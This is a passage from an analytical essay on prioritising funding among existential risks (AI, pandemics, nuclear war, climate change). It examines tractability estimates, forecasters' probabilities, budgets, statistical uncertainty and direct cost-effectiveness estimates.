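If tractability spans a factor of 100, as Kwa argued, it could reverse six of these twelve comparisons, including every comparison of AI with pandemics or nuclear war. On Ord's estimates, an f of 1% for AI and 3% for nuclear war would put nuclear war first.

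Large ratios are harder to overcome than they look, because f can't be more than 100%. If f is 1% for AI, climate change would need an f of 810% to catch up on Ord's estimates. Even with the most optimistic f for climate philanthropy, 15%, climate change would come out ahead only if f for AI were below 0.02%, which is a tenth of the lowest published estimate. The ratio of 15 between pandemics and climate change is a different matter. Taking 15% for climate change and the 0.6% that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme implies for biosecurity, climate change wins. (The 15% is a share of expected economic damage, though, and f for existential risk could be much lower.)

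### Whose estimate of p?

Ord's p for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', and his p for engineered pandemics is 330 times theirs, but they almost agree about nuclear war. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Ord counts any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, including catastrophes that leave many survivors, while the tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. His estimates also cover a period that ends 20 years later.

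The superforecasters put less work into their pandemic figure than into their others. The institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organisers left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them once, in a survey afterwards. The forecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens differs from Ord's more than any of their others, and they didn't discuss it in teams for months as they did AI and nuclear war.

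The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years at 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for pandemics of all kinds. Using these forecasts instead of the extinction forecasts raises nuclear war's lead over AI from a factor of 8.6 to a factor of 83. So a donor who cares mainly about people alive today could rank the risks differently from one who cares mainly about extinction, even if they agree about every forecast.

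Some disagreements about p have little effect on the ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. The experts' median for extinction was 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, each seven to eight times the superforecasters' figure. These differences almost cancel, so nuclear war leads AI by a factor of 8.1 on the experts' estimates and 8.6 on the superforecasters'.

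A framing effect that surprised the institute's own staff might also leave the ranking of the four risks unchanged. When researchers asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. If the format lowers every estimate by the same factor, it doesn't affect the ranking, but it would still affect whether any of the risks deserves money that could go to malaria nets.

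The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had given extinction from AI a median probability of 0.225% in the tournament, but in the survey they gave it 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Many people now expect general intelligence much sooner than that. With a p of 1% for AI, nuclear war's lead over AI falls to a factor of 3.3.

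Newer figures for AI are mostly closer to Ord's. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers who answered one question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If we keep Ord's 3.3% for pandemics, AI ranks slightly behind pandemics using the median and 2.7 times ahead using the mean. The event's self-selected audience at Harvard gave a median of around 50%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a much lower figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

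Individual experts disagree far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Anyone who agrees with LeCun should rank AI last whatever its f. Its survey found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, which might explain some of the disagreement. More discussion may not end it, though. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of debate, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either side's views.

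### Which budget?

Setting f equal assumes that another $42 million would remove the same share of nuclear risk as another $1.85 billion would remove of AI risk. That is doubtful, because governments do most of the work on nuclear risk. Suppose the whole field spends $2 billion a year, including nonproliferation programmes, and a private dollar does as much as a public one. Doubling the $42 million of philanthropy would then be only 0.03 of a doubling for the field.

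If R is $2 billion for nuclear war and f is still equal, AI leads nuclear war by a factor of 108 on Ord's estimates and 5.6 on the superforecasters'. AI therefore comes first in both rankings. The choice of which spending to count also matters for climate change, whose budget is about 130 times larger if we count all climate finance instead of only philanthropy.

The tournament's participants seem to have thought about budgets in this way. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one. The institute also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, and in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear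 war first. The institute suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

Budgets also change over time. The donor adviser Longview Philanthropy estimates, in an undated list of what large sums could buy, that increasing AI safety funding tenfold would cost $1.5 billion. If that covers one year, the field was receiving about $170 million a year when the list was written, an eleventh of the 2026 total.

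### How likely is a reversal?

A break-even ratio shows how large a difference in f would reverse a ranking, but not how likely that difference is. To estimate that likelihood, we need a probability distribution for f. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of f follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice when an estimate could be wrong by some factor in either direction. If the median is 1% and the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, there is about a two-thirds chance that f is between 0.1% and 10%.

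Suppose one problem leads another by g orders of magnitude, and that the errors in the two values of f are independent, with standard deviations of s₁ and s₂ orders of magnitude. The difference between two independent bell curves is another bell curve, so

chance that the ranking is wrong = Φ(−g ÷ √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a hundredfold gap g is 2, and if both standard deviations are 1, the square root is 1.41. The true ranking is therefore reversed only if the difference is at least 1.41 standard deviations from what we expected, in the wrong direction. The chance of that is 8%.

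| Gap | Each f uncertain by half an order | Each f uncertain by one order | One order, errors half correlated | Each f and each p uncertain by one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | under 0.01% | 2% | 0.1% | 7% |

The first column of results roughly fits someone who is 95% sure that f lies within Kwa's factor of 100. The second fits someone who thinks there is about a one in three chance that f lies outside that range. Correlated errors make reversals in the ranking less likely. For example, if AI systems made all research more productive, f might rise for both AI and pandemics.

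With one order of magnitude of uncertainty in each f, Ord's estimates imply a 44% chance that pandemics actually rank above AI, a 40% chance that nuclear war does, and only a 2% chance that climate change does. The 2% is probably too high, because a lognormal distribution allows impossible values of f above 100%.

Two problems with similar scores may still differ greatly in value. If we estimate the same value for both and each f is uncertain by one order of magnitude, there is an even chance that one is at least nine times as good as the other, but we don't know which. Similar scores therefore aren't a reason to stop investigating, since learning more about f could be very valuable.

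### Why uncertainty raises the average

80,000 Hours defines solvability as an expected value, so the ranking should use the mean of f and not the median. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^((2.303 × s)² ÷ 2)

where s is again the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. If s is a half, the mean is 1.9 times the median. If s is 1, it is 14 times the median. Two causes can therefore both have a median f of 1%, while one has an expected f of 1.9% and the other 14%, about seven times as much, only because we know less about it.

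About 90% of the higher mean comes from the one-in-six chance that f is over 10%, and some of that comes from impossible values above 100%. Counting those values as exactly 100% lowers the mean from 14% to 7.7%, so the more uncertain cause has four times the expected f of the other instead of seven. An adjustment of this size would still be enough to reverse any of Ord's rankings of AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

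The arithmetic is correct, since a small chance of solving the whole problem counts towards f. But people will underrate speculative causes if they fill in the rubric with the value they think most likely, and overrate them if they invent wide ranges for causes they know nothing about.

### The optimiser's curse

The optimiser's curse is a reason to adjust in the opposite direction too. If we estimate the value of several causes and choose the highest, we will tend to choose one that we have overestimated. Suppose four causes are equally good, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The highest estimate will typically be about 11 times too high, or about 35 times with ten causes.

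The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average for all causes. If v is how much causes really vary and s is the error in an estimate, both in orders of magnitude, the share of the estimated gap that we should keep is

v² ÷ (v² + s²)

When v and s are equal, this is one half. On a logarithmic scale, half of a hundredfold gap is a tenfold gap, and half of a 10,000-fold gap is a hundredfold gap.

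If the errors are all the same size, this correction makes the gaps smaller without changing the order, but if they differ, the order can change. Suppose causes really vary by half an order of magnitude. A speculative cause looks 100 times better than average, with an error of one order of magnitude, and a well-studied one looks ten times better, with an error of a quarter of an order of magnitude. After the correction, the speculative cause is 2.5 times better than average and the well-studied one 6.3 times. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, the summary of a series from a research organisation that compares causes, argues that estimates of long-term effects should get less weight because uncertainty grows the further ahead we look.

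Uncertainty raises the value of a cause in one calculation and lowers it in the other because we have already taken different information into account in each. A rough guess of 1% is a noisy measurement, so we should first combine it with what we know about the tractability of other problems, which usually lowers an unusually high guess. The resulting distribution is what we believe about f, and we can then take its mean.

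### The two-envelopes problem

It is tempting to skip the separate values of f and estimate how many times more tractable one problem is than another. Averaging these ratios can give contradictory answers. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

| Possibility | f for AI | f for pandemics | AI ÷ pandemics | Pandemics ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about AI | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
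| Pessimistic about AI | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| Average | 5.05% | 1% | 5.05 | 5.05 |

AI is on average five times as tractable as pandemics when measured in units of pandemic tractability, but pandemics are on average five times as tractable as AI when measured in units of AI tractability. This is an example of the two-envelopes problem, named after a puzzle in which the same reasoning leads you to swap envelopes whichever one you hold.

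The ranking depends on the values of f themselves. In this table, the expected f is five times as high for AI as for pandemics. Suppose instead that f were certain to be 1% for AI, and either 0.1% or 10% for pandemics. Both ratios would stay the same, but pandemics would have the higher expected f. So we should average f for each problem, as a percentage of the risk, before comparing them. The break-even ratios avoid this error because they compare single estimates without averaging.

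### What drives Rethink Priorities' models?

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that covers global health, animal welfare and extinction risks. Users give each uncertain input a range, and the model draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges. Over the long term, work on extinction risks had by far the highest expected value. This result depended most on how long humanity would last if it survived the next few decades and how fast it would spread through space.

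Both of these are separate from p, f and R. They determine how much we lose if humanity dies out, so they can determine whether extinction risks deserve more money than malaria. But they mostly cancel when we compare one extinction risk with another, because the loss is roughly the same whether the cause is a virus or an AI system.

The result was also unstable. For one very large project in the model, the default settings gave a 97.3% chance of no effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, and the harm was 30% as large as the benefit. At those odds, only about 4,000 of the 150,000 draws would have any effect, and about 1,200 of those would be harmful. The average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next because a few draws with an enormous future dominated it. Rethink Priorities needed billions of draws to get a steady answer.

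The model samples each input independently, so it ignores any correlations between them, which could matter more than any of the ranges. For example, Rethink Priorities suggests that a project's chance of backfiring might be correlated with how fast humanity could settle space. If projects tended to backfire in the futures where the most was at stake, their expected value could be hugely negative.

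Rethink Priorities (2026) has since launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among other funds. These include Longview's funds for AI and nuclear policy and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, but no climate fund yet. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says that small changes in how it splits the total extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift a significant part of the money. Another uncertain assumption it lists is how much specific work can reduce these risks. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in the split among the three catastrophic-risk funds than in its other recommendations, because the relative size of the risks is so uncertain.

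Moral assumptions also have a large effect. In replies to readers of the launch post, staff explained that the catastrophic-risk funds score far higher if effects more than 500 years away get more than trivial weight. The model therefore combines 14 worldviews. Five of them, which together have 30% of the total weight, exclude effects more than 100 years away.

Rethink Priorities also cuts the value of all work outside AI by 40%, because advanced AI might make that work irrelevant. Staff chose this figure after informally asking several people. A reader thought it was too low, but raising it to 90% gave AI little more money and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, since the cut applies to biosecurity and nuclear work too. Money taken from one cause doesn't automatically go to the cause with the highest expected value, because each fund's returns diminish as it grows and some worldviews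 avoid work with a low chance of success. Rethink Priorities is still working on a fuller analysis of which inputs matter most.

### Is a hundredfold gap enough?

80,000 Hours considers a gap of four points (a factor of 100) enough for reasonable confidence in a ranking, and a gap of three or less a close call. If only the two values of f are uncertain, each by one order of magnitude, the higher-ranked problem is actually better 92% of the time with a four-point gap and 86% with a three-point gap. If p is also uncertain by the same amount, these figures fall to 84% and 77%.

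So "reasonable confidence" is about right, but the fourth point isn't special. The rule is too cautious for someone who knows each f to within half an order of magnitude and has no doubts about p or R, because the ranking would then be right 98% of the time even with a three-point gap.

With the philanthropic budgets in the first table, the rule doesn't settle whether AI ranks above or below pandemics or nuclear war under either set of estimates. It ranks AI and nuclear war above climate change under both.

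The expected gap between two problems can be smaller than the gap in their scores. Suppose the scores differ by a factor of 100, and f is uncertain by one order of magnitude for the lower-ranked problem and by half an order for the leader. Averaging over that uncertainty cuts the gap to about 25, and the optimiser's curse could reduce it further. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons for not believing its own 10,000-fold gaps. A very high score may be a mistake, and work on a problem that doesn't seem pressing could turn out to be useful in ways nobody expected. The second reason limits the true gap, because if work on any serious problem indirectly does at least 1% as much good as work on the best one, no gap can be larger than 100.

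### When p or R matters more than f

The choice of f can matter more than the choice of p when we compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, but p matters more when we compare pandemics with nuclear war. If we start with the same f for two risks, choosing different values within Kwa's range can change the comparison by a factor of up to 100. Replacing Ord's p with the superforecasters' changes the comparison of AI with pandemics by a factor of 12, AI with nuclear war by 20, and pandemics with nuclear war by 240. Ord thinks pandemics are 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is seven times as dangerous as pandemics. People who disagree that much about p are unlikely to agree on a ranking by refining f.

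The budget estimate, R, matters most when someone assumes equal tractability or takes f, the risk reduced per doubling, from another source. Counting $2 billion instead of $42 million as spending on nuclear risk then changes every comparison with nuclear war by a factor of 48. If we estimate f separately for each budget, most of this difference should disappear, as it did for biosecurity.

Growth in R is a real change, though. Annual funding for AI safety has risen 185-fold since Wiblin's 2017 estimate. With Ord's p and an f of 1%, reducing AI risk by one basis point would have cost $1 million then and would cost $185 million now. A ranking from 2017 would be badly out of date even if estimates of AI's danger and tractability had not changed.

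If one accepts Ord's p and the philanthropic budgets, the order of the top three risks depends on f, since they are within a factor of 2.3 of each other. The choice of programme within one field can change f by more than that. On a base of $1 billion, f for biosecurity is 0.6% for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme, and it would be 5.5% for the respirator stockpile if the stockpile removed a tenth of the risk. If f is 1% for both AI and nuclear war, pandemics rank third at 0.6% and first at 5.5%.

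## Is it better to estimate cost-effectiveness directly?

The researcher John Halstead thinks it is better to estimate cost-effectiveness directly for important decisions. Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, so anyone who knows f and R for a problem of known size already knows what another dollar would achieve. Halstead sees no reason to split that answer into three parts. He argues that people use the framework because they can't estimate cost-effectiveness, but that the per-doubling definition requires the same knowledge. The definition also means that 80,000 Hours' scores implied a cost-effectiveness estimate for each problem, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

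A direct estimate can be made without knowing the size of the whole problem or current spending. Halstead's best example comes from the economist Lant Pritchett, who put the cost of employing all the world's economists from 1960 to 2010 at $300 billion. China's change of economic strategy added about $14 trillion to its output. If economists raised the chance of that change by four percentage points, their work was worth $560 billion, or $1.87 per dollar spent. A well-studied programme of direct help for poor households returned $1.72 per dollar. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how large a problem "economic growth" is, though the four-point figure is still a judgement.

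### Halstead's alternative

Halstead and his colleagues at Founders Pledge define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra unit of resources, which Kwa calls absolute tractability. Under this definition, neglectedness is one of the things that affect it. On a graph of good done against money spent, importance is the curve's final height, and neglectedness is how far along the curve we are now. The curve's shape depends on everything else, such as political opposition, economic incentives and how many people have to cooperate.

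To compare two problems, Halstead would first divide the importance of each by its current funding. He would then compare the other influences on tractability at equal funding, and judge whether the differences are large enough to reverse the first ranking. This gives a clear answer when one problem is bigger, more neglected and easier, but often neither problem is all three. Nuclear power, for example, gets less attention than renewable energy but is arguably less popular at any level of funding, and the method has no rule for weighing its neglect against its unpopularity. Halstead accepts that the rankings are coarse, because he thinks a quick method shouldn't give precise ones.

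Readers criticized this version too. One thought it would be hard to judge tractability while pretending not to know how well funded a problem is. Another pointed out that the method still fails when a problem has no funding, since a single poor person whom nobody helps would rank above every funded problem. Halstead replied that this was an extreme case and that the method could still be useful for comparing diseases.

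### Are the parts easier to estimate than the whole?

The main reply to Halstead came from a reader who used technical AI safety as an example. The reader couldn't say how much good $1,000 would do, or what share of the problem $100 would solve, but felt more confident about the value of solving the problem, the effect of doubling the field and the amount already spent. Each of these three quantities is also easier to check against common sense. Another commenter couldn't see the difference, because both approaches require some idea of how much money would "solve" AI safety.

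Asteroid detection is a good test because we know much more about it. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) reports that astronomers have spent about $600 million and tracked over 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. An impact by an asteroid of 1 to 10 kilometres might kill 1.9 billion people. The search has lowered the estimated chance of one in the next century from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 120,000, which leaves 16,000 expected deaths. If another $1.2 billion could reduce these almost to zero, as Newberry supposes, each life saved would cost $75,000.

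Going from $600 million to $1.8 billion is 1.6 doublings, so f would be 63%. But Halstead is right about this case, because we can calculate f only after assuming what the $1.2 billion achieves, and the $600 million cancels when we turn f back into a cost per life.

The reader was right, though, that separate inputs make an estimate easier to check. Finding an asteroid saves nobody unless people can deflect it or prepare for the impact. Newberry puts the chance that they can at 5% or more when he evaluates the past search, but leaves it out for the future one. With the same 5%, the future search costs $1.5 million per life saved, compared with $31,600 for the past one. We can spot the omission only because he lists his inputs separately. But the useful inputs were the chance of impact, the number of deaths and the chance of averting them, and the check didn't use the per-doubling definition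 of tractability.

For AI safety, the usual three factors are more helpful than a direct estimate. Surveys of p and counts of staff and money come from different people, so a critic can accept both and dispute only f. With a single guess at the risk removed per dollar, the critic can't tell which part to dispute.

### Opinions in numerical form

Lizka Vaintrob objects that these estimates can easily become "conclusion-laundering", in which authors turn their existing opinions into numbers without adding independent evidence. This needn't be deliberate. Someone who makes each of three uncertain inputs three times too favourable to one cause overstates its value 27-fold. If they also make each input three times too unfavourable to a rival, the comparison is wrong by a factor of 729.

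Vaintrob still finds the framework useful for quick comparisons of narrow, similar problems like malaria and diabetes, where much of the evidence, such as death counts and drug trials, doesn't depend on the author's opinion. She thinks the results should change our minds less as problems become broader, more speculative or less alike. AI and climate change are much broader and more speculative problems than malaria and diabetes, and less alike.

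Direct estimates can also make opinions look like objective findings, and Vaintrob warns about long chains of uncertain inputs in any quantitative method. She suggests starting with the quantities we know best and seeing what we can estimate from them, even if the result answers a slightly different question. It also helps to change several inputs together, as someone with a different worldview would, and to make a second estimate by an unrelated method. To assess a new research group, for instance, she might compare its likely output over three years with that of a similar project.

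### Direct estimates for catastrophic risks

*Reducing the risk of human extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids. Halstead reports the result as about $2.50 per life saved. The cost is so low because Matheny counted future generations. He also assumed that the system would be 50% effective. If it were 5% effective, the cost per life saved would be ten times as high.

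AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* reuses that 50% for a different programme, which costs $250 million a year. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, also supposes that American planetary defence has halved the risk, and calls this a "back-of-the envelope guess". NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022, which is some evidence that deflection works, but Chevalier says the chance of success against a real threat isn't clear.

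In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed case for government spending. They assess a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to transport and pollution rules. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

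Such a reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose the government pays at the start and gets the benefit ten years later, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on how much we value future generations.

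The estimate depends on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. To defend this figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar", but it only restates the figure. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so they are assuming that the package would cut that risk by about 5%. Their best estimate is a cut of 0.5 points, or 27%.

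On the paper's cautious assumptions, the package pays for itself if it reduces risk by 0.06 percentage points, so the result would reverse if the true effect were half the paper's minimum of 0.1 points. With a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, 0.025 points would be enough. We can't use either calculation to choose which risk to work on, because the paper doesn't divide the 0.1 points among the three. About 94% of the itemised cost is for biological measures, with no more than $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI.

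| Direct estimate | Money | Assumed effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | $20 billion | 50% effective against extinction-level asteroids | $2.50 per life, as Halstead reports it |
| Newberry, past search | $600 million | 5% chance that a warning averts the deaths | $31,600 per life, ignoring future generations |
| Chevalier | $3 billion | asteroid risk to the US halved | about $0.75 million per American life |
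| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion | risk of global catastrophe cut by 0.1 points | benefits of $646 billion |
| Jones | 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years | a third of AI extinction risk removed | the best level of spending |

The last row comes from Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* His baseline assumes that money could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, removing the first 1% of the risk would cost the US about $840 billion. Greaves and MacAskill thought $1 billion would be enough. Both figures are guesses about the same quantity, and calculating cost-effectiveness directly did not bring them any closer.

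More elaborate modelling hasn't solved this either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast AI development should proceed. It measures safety knowledge by the protection it provides, so that adding a fixed amount of knowledge always halves the danger. But it is "unknown" how much knowledge a given amount of research produces, and the paper's scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

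### Asking experts

We could ask experts what a specified budget increase would change. Recent surveys have asked similar questions without specifying a budget. *Expert Survey* (2025), which aimed to guide funders, asked specialists which technical challenges would most reduce severe harm from AI if someone tackled them. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in existential risk said whether each area should get more or fewer resources. They leaned slightly towards fewer for work on misaligned AI and strongly towards more for work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic noted that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated memos promoting the second area. Even a representative group's answers would show only whether each area should get more or less money.

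The largest of these exercises is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They made these estimates both for business as usual and for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

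With those efforts, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 9% for misaligned AI. Each is a relative cut of around 45%. If one doubling of resources could pay for the measures, f would be about 45%, but if they needed a hundredfold increase, f would be about 7%. Saeri and colleagues gave no budget because they worried that experts would anchor on a number, such as a percentage of GDP, without knowing what it meant in practice. As a result, the experts may have imagined very different programmes.

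Naming the measures removes some of this ambiguity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

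A donor would still have to estimate how much their money would raise the chance that those safeguards are put in place. If a $5 million campaign raised that chance by two percentage points, it would lower the annual risk in this scenario by 0.017 percentage points (2% of 0.85). The experts also badly misjudged AI progress. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. That is a reason to be cautious about their estimates for the safeguards, though it doesn't show that those estimates are wrong.

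### Forecasts with and without funding

Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of over 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Researchers could ask the same question about a world where safety funding doubles and one where it doesn't. Since funding tends to rise when AI looks more dangerous, they should specify that the extra money is an unexpected gift unrelated to recent events.

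Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 soon enough to learn from it, so forecasters could instead predict intermediate outcomes, such as whether a DNA company would adopt screening with and without a funded adviser. If a funder then assigned advisers at random, the results would show whether the advisers helped and whether the forecasters were right. But the funder would need about 300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 20% to 30%, and there are too few countries to test treaty work this way.

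### Evaluating past grants

We know what happened after past grants, but not what would have happened without them. Founders Pledge had to guess this when it credited private grants with a tenth of the Soviet warheads dismantled.

Asteroids come closest to having a measured record of risk. Open Philanthropy reports that NASA had expected the risk in 2008 to average about 150 deaths a year, while a 2010 review put the remaining risk at 91. But most of the value of a search lies in the small chance that it finds an asteroid heading for Earth in time to act. When astronomers find that an asteroid will miss us, the estimated risk falls, although they haven't prevented an impact. Newberry therefore evaluates the search using the 1 in 5,000 chance that people would have given before it began. Using what astronomers know now would make the $600 million seem to have bought almost nothing, because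 they have found no large asteroid on course to hit us.
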